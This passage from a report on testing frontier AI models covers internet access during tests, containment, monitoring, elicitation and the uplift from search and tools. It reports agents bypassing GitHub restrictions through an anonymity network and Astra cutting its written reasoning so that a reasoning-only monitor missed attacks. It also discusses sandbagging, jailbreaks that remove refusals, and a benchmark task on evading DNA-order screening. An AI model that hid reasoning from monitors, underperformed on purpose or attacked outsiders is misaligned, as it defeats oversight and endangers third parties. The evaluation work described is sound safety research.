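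How much the restriction limits the test depends on why the model needed the internet. AISI allowed internet access mainly so that agents could download tools, and a local copy can supply most of those. But a copy can't supply pages that nobody thought to save, or people to deceive, and deception is part of many real attacks. Testers can't ethically measure that ability on strangers, so the only substitute is a simulation. AISI's later test of Astra shows the weakness of simulations, because the model sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulated world.

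Testers can limit the loss by starting with the most contained condition and adding access only while the answer remains in doubt. If a model crosses the threshold offline, they need not test it with more access, because users will have at least as much material. In Irregular's tests, Astra, working offline, solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and attacking flaws in real products, and its successes included previously unknown flaws in browsers and mobile phones. Wider access is worth considering only if the model fails and testers need to know whether missing material caused the failure.

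### Containing the test

The simplest precaution is a rule that blocks all outgoing connections except to listed addresses. Listing a whole website usually allows too much. A code-hosting site such as GitHub offers downloads, but it also lets users create accounts, post messages and propose changes to other people's projects. In AISI's incident, an agent used an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. A good rule therefore limits the kind of request as well as the destination. OpenAI similarly limited ChatGPT agent's command line at launch to downloading images and certain datasets. A download request can still leak data through its address, so testers should also restrict which addresses the agent can construct.

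Local mirrors remove most of the need for an internet connection. Testers copy software packages, manuals and public databases to a server inside the test network and record the date. This replaces live access with a fixed set of material that others can reuse. However, an agent could attack the mirror. One of OpenAI's tests includes a deliberately flawed package server on the test network to see whether an agent will attack it instead of the permitted target. Testers should make a mirror read-only, keep it separate from their other systems and store no answers or passwords on it.

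Monitoring has to work during the run. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of it only when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. A monitor built for the test could have blocked the actions earlier, and AISI is now introducing one. OpenAI's internal system monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, including evaluations, and can alert staff who can stop the work.

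A monitor needs to see the agent's actions because the agent's written reasoning can be incomplete. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and told it that a monitor was reading only its reasoning, the model wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. Outside testers may have even less reasoning to read. AISI had planned to use summaries of Astra's reasoning to monitor its cyber tests, but found that the summaries were missing in up to 80% of cases on long simulated attacks.

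Some precautions belong in the task itself. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works. Testers can run a known solution in the exact environment the agent will use. They can also give targets domain names with endings reserved for testing, which would have prevented the confusion over the real website in Irregular's test.

Telling a model that everything around it is simulated is dangerous if the connection turns out to be live. It is safer to list the permitted targets and say that anything else may be real and is off limits, because that instruction still holds if the isolation fails. Explicit limits helped greatly with Astra in AISI's simulation, but instructions can't replace a technical barrier. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI replayed its July incident with Mythos 5, telling the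 model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks.

A firewall also can't guarantee that a test is closed-book, because testers usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, which may offer their own search tool. Those searches happen outside the test network, where the tester's rules don't apply. To guard against this, testers can turn off every built-in tool in the request, inspect the responses for search calls, and ask the model about a page they put online that morning. If it can report what the page contains, the test isn't closed-book. Before each batch of runs, testers should also try to reach an outside address from inside the test machine. This check could have exposed a mistake like Irregular's before any model started work.

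### Choosing for a cyber test

A developer may want to argue that a new model can't break into a well-defended company network without human help. AISI built a range called Zero Energy to test this kind of claim. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as an imitation company network whose security design has been reviewed and which has no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT models solved it with their cyber safeguards off.

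For this test, a fixed document set on a local mirror, with no outside connection, is a better choice than open web access, even though the attacker in this scenario has the open web. The agent will have attack tools, and the developer will have told it to break into something, so a mistake could do more harm here than in almost any other test.

1. Copy the standard security tools, their manuals, the documentation for the software in the range and public records of known flaws. Record the date of the copy.
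2. Confirm that the test machine can't reach the internet and that the model's own search is off.
3. Check that the task works. In a range with a planted route, testers can run the known solution. A range like Zero Energy has none, so they can check only that its services and instructions are correct, and must plan for an agent that faces an impossible task.
4. List the permitted targets in the prompt, and run a live monitor that can stop the agent.
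5. Log every outside page or file that the agent asks for and can't get.

If the model passes the test with restricted access, it has crossed the threshold, and more access would not change that. If it fails, evaluators can use the log to estimate roughly how much the restriction hurt its performance. An agent that rarely asked for anything outside the mirror probably failed for other reasons. If it kept asking for the same missing manual, evaluators should provide the manual and run the test again.

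If the model still fails and requests material that the testers can't predict, they can add a read-only search tool that gives it filtered access to the live web. A separate service would fetch the pages and pass the text to the agent, which would still have no connection of its own. The service should accept only search words and choices from its own list of results, so that the agent can't send requests to addresses it has made up. An unrestricted connection would mainly add the ability to act on outsiders, and it's hard to see what finding would justify that. The developer should instead state that the test didn't cover deceiving real people or using outside servers, and should not claim that the model can't do either.

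### Choosing for a biology test

An evaluation might use a set of unpublished troubleshooting questions to test whether a model gives novices meaningful help with laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio ran tests of this general type on OpenAI's latest model before its release in November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates knowledge questions from agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools to carry out a long piece of work. The model scored about 61% on one set of virology questions, excluding refusals, far above the median human expert.

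For knowledge questions, the filtered live web is the better choice because the novice will have a product that searches. The model only needs to read, so it can work without a command line or any way to post. The filter should block pages that discuss the test, and testers should save every page the model opens. They should also run the same questions closed-book to see whether the model depends on search.

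SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent in 2025 suggests that a closed-book test alone could miss abilities that depend on search. OpenAI reported that the agent did about as well as o3 on tasks that gain little from combining several sources, and better on those that gain a lot. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. The sample is small, and the comparison somewhat favours the agent because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Even so, the result makes a closed-book failure weak evidence that a product with search would also fail.

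The same tests show why testers should log searches even when they have allowed them. Partway through, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and reasoning and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's on the questions it answered this way. A tester who checked only the access setting would have recorded these as open-book results, even though the agent had more or less stopped looking things up.

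Live search also sends the model's queries to an outside company, which could reveal unpublished questions or sensitive lines of inquiry. If the questions are too sensitive for that, testers can have the model search a large, fixed collection of saved scientific papers instead. A fixed set also suits many agentic biology tasks. In one SecureBio task, the agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from scientific papers, so testers can supply the papers and the necessary software in advance.

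Before seeing any scores, testers should write down which access condition will decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Testers could divide access conditions the same way, using the run with search to decide and treating the closed-book run as informational. If the closed-book score is higher, perhaps because irrelevant pages distracted the model during the search run, the developer should use that score instead, since a user can turn search off.

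The saved pages can be reused as a fixed document set for the next model, which makes the two models easier to compare. A stronger model may search for pages that the first one never opened, so evaluators should also test it on the live web.

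## Getting the strongest performance out of the model before release

Once testers have decided what a model may access, they have to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools, multiple attempts or further training. This is called elicitation. A model can fail because it refuses the task, because a tool crashes, or because it stops early with most of its budget unused. Users may overcome any of these obstacles within days of release. Good elicitation narrows the elicitation gap, but it can't prevent capability drift.

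### The elicitation procedure

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for elicitation in 2024 to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work first. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Much of it reappears in later guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and in UK AISI's July 2025 checklist, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The checklist also includes running a pilot study and reporting techniques that didn't help. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) refers agent testers to a METR protocol, among other sources.

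Testers start by removing refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may show only that the model refused. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping a test-only version with few restrictions. Even people with few resources can get around refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat them) or basic fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

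The model then needs suitable tools. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit into its input. A new model should follow instructions and use these tools at least as well as the previous generation. If it doesn't, the testers' set-up is probably faulty.

Next, testers improve the prompts and scaffold on practice tasks and keep the real test tasks for the final measurement, because a system tuned on the test itself might do well only on those tasks. The practice tasks should be about as hard as the test. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the three scaffolds that differed so much with Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions scored within 3 percentage points of one another on the easier ones, again leaving out runs affected by a bug. A team that practised only on easy questions would have had little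 reason to prefer any of them. Testers also need to tune for each model. On the harder questions, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat the simplest one for Claude models, but not for Google's or OpenAI's.

The model should also get many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Retrying helps only a user who can tell which attempt worked. An attacker can see whether an exploit runs, but a novice with 20 different answers to a laboratory question may not know which is right.

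A single long attempt can matter as much as many short ones. UK AISI, working with Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in cyber tests. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite could be solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Models completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a budget that was large enough a year ago may now be too small.

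More computing doesn't always improve scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. UK AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether larger budgets still let models solve harder tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets, and warns that a flat curve may reflect the test's design rather than the model's limits.

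### Reading and sorting the failures

When the model still fails, testers read the record of each run to find out why. METR sorts the causes into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| Easily fixed ("spurious") | The model refuses, the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model gives up with plenty of budget left | Fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
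| A fix here might cause trouble elsewhere ("tradeoff") | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, or guesses instead of looking something up | Fix the main causes on the practice tasks, then either fix the rest or let them stand |
| No obvious fix ("real") | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or lacks a fact that only one task requires | Try to improve performance on the practice tasks, then let the remaining failures stand |

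Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 test tasks, and testers trace 12 of the 70 failures to easily fixed causes. They fix the set-up and rerun those 12 tasks, still counting the other 58 as failures. The model passes nine of the 12, so its score rises to 39. Counting all 12 as passes without rerunning them would be quicker, and would err towards overestimating the model by giving it a score of 42.

METR treats the kind of missing fact in the table's last example as a real limitation, but a model that can search might be able to look it up. Testers can give the model the fact and run the task again. If it then succeeds, the original failure is weak support for arguing that the model lacks the capability.

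METR also lists warning signs. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on repeated runs of one task may mean that the agent sometimes crashes or the instructions are ambiguous. Many failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the total score falls significantly after testers exclude or rerun faulty runs, someone may be gaming the evaluation.

Testers can check their elicitation procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, such as one trained to hide a skill until it receives a password. *The Elicitation Game* uses models of this kind to compare elicitation techniques. METR asks testers to declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to do so.

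Further training is the most demanding step. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies underestimate risk if they never train a version for the dangerous task. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, noted in a comparison that Anthropic and OpenAI had tested versions that do not refuse requests but had not reported training any for dangerous tasks.

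Outsiders often can't tell how well a developer carried out these steps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the reports it examined, including those for Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave full details of elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported, but found that the other five companies it covered mentioned none.

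### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study that included training a model for dangerous tasks. The company was about to release the weights of gpt-oss, which would let anyone retrain the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a capable attacker might achieve with the larger of its two versions. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

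The researchers trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while it reasoned, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raised biology scores. They combined existing biology question sets with the browsing tasks used to train deep research. They also had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

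The table compares the trained model with a version of o3 without refusals and with open-weight models available at the time.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, which specialists rarely write down | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three tested |
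| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

On four other tests from SecureBio, the trained model scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models. That finding contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

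Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a question and the most common answer is used, added nothing on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Voting can correct an occasional slip, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. We therefore can't infer much from this result about other ways of using more compute, such as longer research or a separate model that judges the answers.

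Training did much less for cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, with a command line and a browser that blocked sites containing solutions. Its score on professional-level tasks rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. The trained model tried to browse only 26% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Other methods, such as having the model choose among several possible next steps, added at most four percentage points.

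Retrying was more promising, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks. A well-funded attacker could perhaps pay for that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but someone attacking a live network probably couldn't make that many without being noticed.

Many of the cyber failures involved poor time management, clumsy tool use or giving up too soon. METR classes some such failures as easily fixed, so its procedure might have produced a higher score. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Weaknesses that remain after so much training may not be easy to remove, but a better scaffold might have managed the time limits for the model.

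The study left several methods untested. Its scaffolds were simple, without teams of subagents to share the work, and the researchers didn't combine gpt-oss with other models or restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Later users could try any of these methods. The researchers also didn't measure the model's ability to carry out AI research, because they thought it was far below the High threshold.

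Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more capable by comparison than it was, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little. They acknowledge that comparing each release with existing models has another weakness, because a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each one added only a little.

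### From the most a model can do to what an actor can get from it

The gpt-oss study specified an attacker and examined what that attacker could achieve with the model. It didn't try to establish the most that anyone could ever do with it. In the notation introduced earlier, these two questions are as follows.

- **What can this model do at most?** Find the highest P(W, S, R, B) over every possible S, R and B.
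- **What can actor *a* get from it in time *t*?** Find the highest P(W′, S, R, B) over everything that *a* can assemble within *t*.

If the actor can't retrain the model, W′ is the original model. Otherwise, W′ is any version the actor could produce from it. Testers can't answer the first question, because they can't try every possible system, but they can attempt the second. The same model might be below a threshold for a student with a subscription and a weekend, but above it for a government laboratory with a year.

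The EU's code of practice for AI developers already requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The Frontier Model Forum ties the necessary effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve. One company's policy also bases its resources for elicitation on those of the actors the company is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which quotes the policy, calls for more detail on what the company assumes those actors' resources to be.

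Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers routinely leave such assumptions vague. Zhang proposes that they describe an actor's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time before testing, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, gives a partial example. Its adversary has general scientific literacy but no specialist knowledge, can hold long conversations with a commercial model, and has no laboratory. The framework excludes agents that work on their own for long periods, so its results don't cover a novice who uses one.

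A developer could abuse this standard by choosing a weak actor, just as it could by choosing unsuitable test tasks. Describing the actor in advance makes this easier to spot. The description can also go out of date, since falling prices may let an individual afford what only a company can afford today.

### Testers who stand in for attackers

A developer can't use real attackers to test a model, so it needs people to stand in for them. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls a stand-in a "bounding adversary" if it is at least as dangerous as the people or models it replaces. If a bounding adversary can't get dangerous performance out of the model, those it replaces shouldn't be able to either.

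Redwood gives the example of using 100 full-time contractors to stand in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber such terrorists and are probably more skilled. Evaluators can check this kind of claim by comparing the two groups' skills and working hours. They should also compare tools and access, because a large team without a browser may be a poor stand-in for a single attacker with a browser.

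The bound weakens as outside methods improve. A lone attacker who can't design a good scaffold can still download one, and so benefits from the work of everyone who publishes. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". It answers that the contractors can read the same publications and use the same new methods. But they can't try methods that appear after they finish testing.

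Redwood treats a deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions hardly change, each with a new test. This works while the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers and can respond to a bad result. It offers little protection after an open release such as gpt-oss, which the developer can't withdraw.

Even a strong team could get a misleading result if the model deliberately performed badly, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on similar tasks can remove this behaviour, because the training rewards better performance. This training may fail if the model holds back only on the final test, or if the people who grade its work can't recognise a better answer.

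### What novices leave unused

Human trials show how much a model helps ordinary users. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity. All participants could use the internet. One group could also use several language models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The control group couldn't use language models and had to avoid AI summaries in search results.

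The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large uplift, an improvement over what people could do with the resources they would otherwise have.

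| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with models | Experts with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Knowledge of human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. They beat the assisted novices on one of the four tests with expert scores, the molecular biology test.

Models working alone often did better than novices with models. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Those novices could have almost doubled their score by copying the best model's answers, but they had no way of knowing which model was best. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

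Users could therefore gain a good deal just by learning when to trust the models, tools and documents they already have. This wouldn't be capability drift, since the system could already give those answers on the test date. But a human trial alone wouldn't show this potential gain, because it measures what people get from a model at their current level of skill. Testers should also run the model alone and, where the tasks are comparable, use the higher score when they assess the threshold.

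Novices assisted by a model sometimes score higher than a model working alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants found some of the questions online, which may have raised the novices' score, but people may well add something on open-ended problems. Outside a benchmark, which supplies the questions, people also have to decide what to ask.

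On one long virology task, novices with models scored 53.4%, no better than the controls' 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because every participant had received the key scientific paper, which left much less for a model to find. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence about how much having the paper mattered.

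The study covered only digital tasks, and just 10 of its 57 participants took the written and multiple-choice tests. The models it used are well behind today's. Still, it supports testing models without refusals, since 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

### A few testers against millions of users

A developer may have a few dozen testers and a few weeks, while millions of people may use the model for years. These users will try prompts and tools that no tester thought of. Most of them mean no harm, but anyone can copy the methods they publish. On this view, even very skilled testers can't explore enough possibilities, because there are so few of them.

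The usual reply is that developers can give testers advantages that users lack. Testers can use a version that never refuses, train it for the task, spend far more on each attempt and ask the model's developers for advice. An attacker who needs weeks to get around safeguards may never reach the testers' starting point. This reply works well for a model that stays on the developer's servers, as long as the testers receive these advantages. It is weaker for an open model, because users can also remove the refusals and train the model.

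Even with extra access, testers can't use methods that nobody has thought of yet. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with the Naptime scaffold shows how much of a model's ability a first test can miss.

To check whether the advantages are large enough, developers could follow the main test by giving an independent team only the access and tools that users will have, and offering a reward for beating the recorded score. If that team succeeds, the first team wasn't a bounding adversary even for methods available at the time. If it fails, the developer has better evidence about current methods, but none about methods that people will invent later. METR (2025), in an example safety framework for developers, therefore calls for safety margins as well as state-of-the-art elicitation.

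## Measuring how much search, documentation and tools add

A model's best score before release doesn't show how much search, documentation or tools contributed, so testers can run the same model again without one of them. This comparison matters most when the model's best score is still below a capability threshold. If one good manual raises the score from 20% to 50%, a better manual published later might raise it above a threshold of 60%.

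### Comparing a model with itself

Testers need to run the model with and without one kind of access, keeping the weights, tasks and budget the same. In the notation P(W, S, R, B), adding documents changes only R, and adding a tool changes only S. Testers then compare the two results on each task, so an unusually hard set of tasks can't favour either condition.

For each task i, let yᵢ₁ be the share of runs that succeed with access and yᵢ₀ the share that succeed without it. With n tasks:

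- difference on one task: dᵢ = yᵢ₁ − yᵢ₀
- average gain: D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n
- spread of the differences: s = √[ Σ(dᵢ − D)² / (n − 1) ]
- standard error of the gain: s / √n
- approximate 95% interval: D ± 1.96 × s / √n

Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks, once closed-book and once with a search tool.

| | Passes with search | Fails with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes closed-book** | 25 | 5 |
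| **Fails closed-book** | 20 | 50 |

The model passes 30 of 100 tasks closed-book and 45 with search, so D is 15 percentage points. The per-task difference is +1 on 20 tasks, −1 on five and 0 on the other 75, which gives a standard deviation of 0.479 and a standard error of 0.048. The 95% interval runs from about 6 to 24 points. If the testers had used two separate sets of 100 tasks and got the same scores, the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points.

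Small tests can't measure a gain of this size. With 30 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would extend about 17 points either side of the estimate and include zero. Testers would need about 350 tasks to narrow it to 5 points either side.

Irrelevant pages may have distracted the model on the five tasks it passed only without search, or the difference may be chance. Testers can check by running the closed-book condition twice and counting how many results change. Results can vary a lot between runs. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same 15 web applications three times. Across the three runs, it found 31 of the 110 tracked flaws, but it found 14 of those 31 in only one run. Running each task several times in each condition makes the comparison much steadier.

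The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. An agent that can't get past one application's login page may miss every flaw behind it, so testing for those flaws gives little more information than a single task would. In such cases, testers should calculate one difference per application and use the number of applications as n.

A model that searches spends tokens on reading, so testers have to decide how to set the budget when they compare runs with and without search. If both runs get the same total number of tokens, the difference in scores measures what a user with a fixed amount of money would gain from search. If the search run gets extra tokens for reading, the difference measures what the material adds when cost is not a limit. Either choice is reasonable, but testers need to state which one they made.

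The difference between a model's scores on the same tasks with and without access can't show why access helped. One capture-the-flag agent nearly doubled its score with web search, and that gain would include any solutions it copied from web pages.

### When the model only lacks a fact

Access helps most when the model has the skill to do a task but lacks a particular piece of information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. They searched every document for suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics,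 and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the knowledge through further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training. This is close to the best evidence an inability argument can have, because these models had never acquired the knowledge, whereas a model that refuses to answer may still have it.

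The same models did much better when given the missing information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. An expert would know each answer, a non-expert would struggle, and anyone with the abstract could answer easily. Given the abstracts, both the filtered and unfiltered models performed well, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them.

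Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, worked better in the open-book test. Models trained this way resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. None of the defences worked when the researchers combined retraining with the open-book test.

The experiment provides little evidence about harder tasks. The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so success showed that a model could read a passage, but not that it could find one or combine several. The models were also small, and the researchers stopped training them while they were still much less capable than other open models of that size. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the same pages without the model, which would limit the uplift. That objection is fair for a simple fact, but it has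 less force where people can find a paper and can't apply it.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, produced a similar result with real searches and much stronger models. Its 335 questions each depend on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the test, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. All 11 models scored below 2% without web search and between 28.0% and 43.2% with it. GPT-5.4 scored highest. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31%.

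A closed-book test alone would have missed nearly all of this ability. This is also a simple case of capability drift from new material. Finding obscure facts is very different from building a weapon, but a dangerous task can depend on a fact the model has never seen.

### When the model has to find the right document

Giving a model a document skips the search step, where much of the performance is lost in practice. *BrowseComp-Plus* tested GPT-5 on 830 questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Replacing a traditional keyword search with a modern retriever raised the model's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, and the model made slightly fewer searches. Even if we ignore that both scores come from the same questions and treat them as independent samples, the 95% interval for the gain is about 10 to 19 percentage points.

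The researchers also tested two weaker models with more kinds of help.

| What the model gets | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 14.6% | 3.5% |
| Modern retriever | 35.4% | 10.4% |
| Modern retriever and a tool for opening whole documents | 43.6% | 11.7% |
| All the supporting documents, supplied directly | 93.5% | 83.3% |

With the best search set-up, GPT-4.1 scored almost four times as high as Qwen3-32B. When both had the right documents, the gap shrank to about 10 points. Qwen3-32B rarely searched more than once per question, although it was instructed to use the tool. An evaluator who saw only its score of 10.4% might conclude that it couldn't do the task, when a scaffold that ran searches for it could have fixed much of the problem.

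To estimate a rough ceiling on what better search could achieve, testers of dangerous capabilities can use the method in the last row: have experts collect the best available material for each task and give it to the model. The ceiling is high in this benchmark because some of the supplied documents contain the answer. For many dangerous tasks, no single page contains the full answer, so the model would have to do more with what it read.

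Search can also lower a score. *LiveBrowseComp* removed from the BrowseComp-Plus collection every document that supported a correct answer, so the search tool could find only irrelevant or misleading documents. Six models averaged 6.2% with this tool, compared with 26.1% closed-book. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers think models often use search to confirm a guess, and abandon a correct guess when they find no support for it. In a separate analysis, they traced more than half of all searches to ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models they examined used it less than a third of the time. Searching in the test was harder than searching the ordinary web because the remaining collection contained many near misses.

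A web filter that removes pages with answers may leave similar pages that don't contain them, and these could push the model's score below its closed-book score. A low score under a filter is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers have also run the model closed-book.

### When looking things up adds little

Access adds little on some tasks, either because the model already knows the material or because it fails for reasons other than missing knowledge. *LiveBrowseComp* ran models with and without tools on several older benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. The last column below shows how much of the no-tools failure rate the tools removed.

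| Model and benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, BrowseComp | 20.4% | 69.8% | 49.4 | 62% |
| MiniMax M2.5, BrowseComp | 44.5% | 73.0% | 28.5 | 51% |
| Seed 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam | 50.2% | 58.2% | 8.0 | 16% |

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, DeepSeek seems to benefit far more from tools than MiniMax. Much of the difference is because MiniMax could already answer more questions from memory and had less room to improve. Tools removed more than half of each model's failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, where questions call for expert reasoning, tools removed about a sixth of Seed 2.0's failures. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 gained 5.8 points on the same exam and Kimi K2.6 gained 9.0.

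These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may use tools better. The models tested could also run code, which can help with calculations, so search alone may have added even less to the exam scores.

A similar contrast appears in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with experienced biologists on three kinds of computer-based task. The scores below are out of 1 and include partial credit.

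| Task | Published method? | Web search? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Human experts (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments for assembly | Yes | No | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | No | Yes | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Both models did worst on the task with no published method, although they could search the web. They designed fragments well without a search tool, presumably because they had learned the standard methods in training. Adding search to the fragment task would probably change the results little, but that wouldn't show that documentation is unimportant, since the models had already learned from it in training.

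The experts did about equally badly on the robot task and the screening task, which gives some reason to doubt that the novel task is simply harder. But their scores may reflect coding skill more than knowledge of biology, since the researchers found programming errors in several submissions. The comparison also rests on limited data because four of the eight models refused all or nearly all of the screening task. The tools differed between tasks too, so we can't treat this as a paired test.

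The best score on the novel task was still more than three times the experts' average. The lack of a published method can hinder a model, but doesn't reliably make it fail.

Agents can also fail to use the tools they have. In the robot task, the agents could try their programs in a simulator, but the researchers suspect the agents didn't always check their work thoroughly. In a separate trial with a real robot, a person sent every error message back to OpenAI's o4-mini-high, an older model. It usually fixed each error in one revision, and all three of its experiments succeeded.

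### Tools and written procedures in cyber tests

Cybersecurity tests show that a tool's value depends on what stops the model from succeeding. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They started with GPT-5.2 and a plain command line, then added three components one after another.

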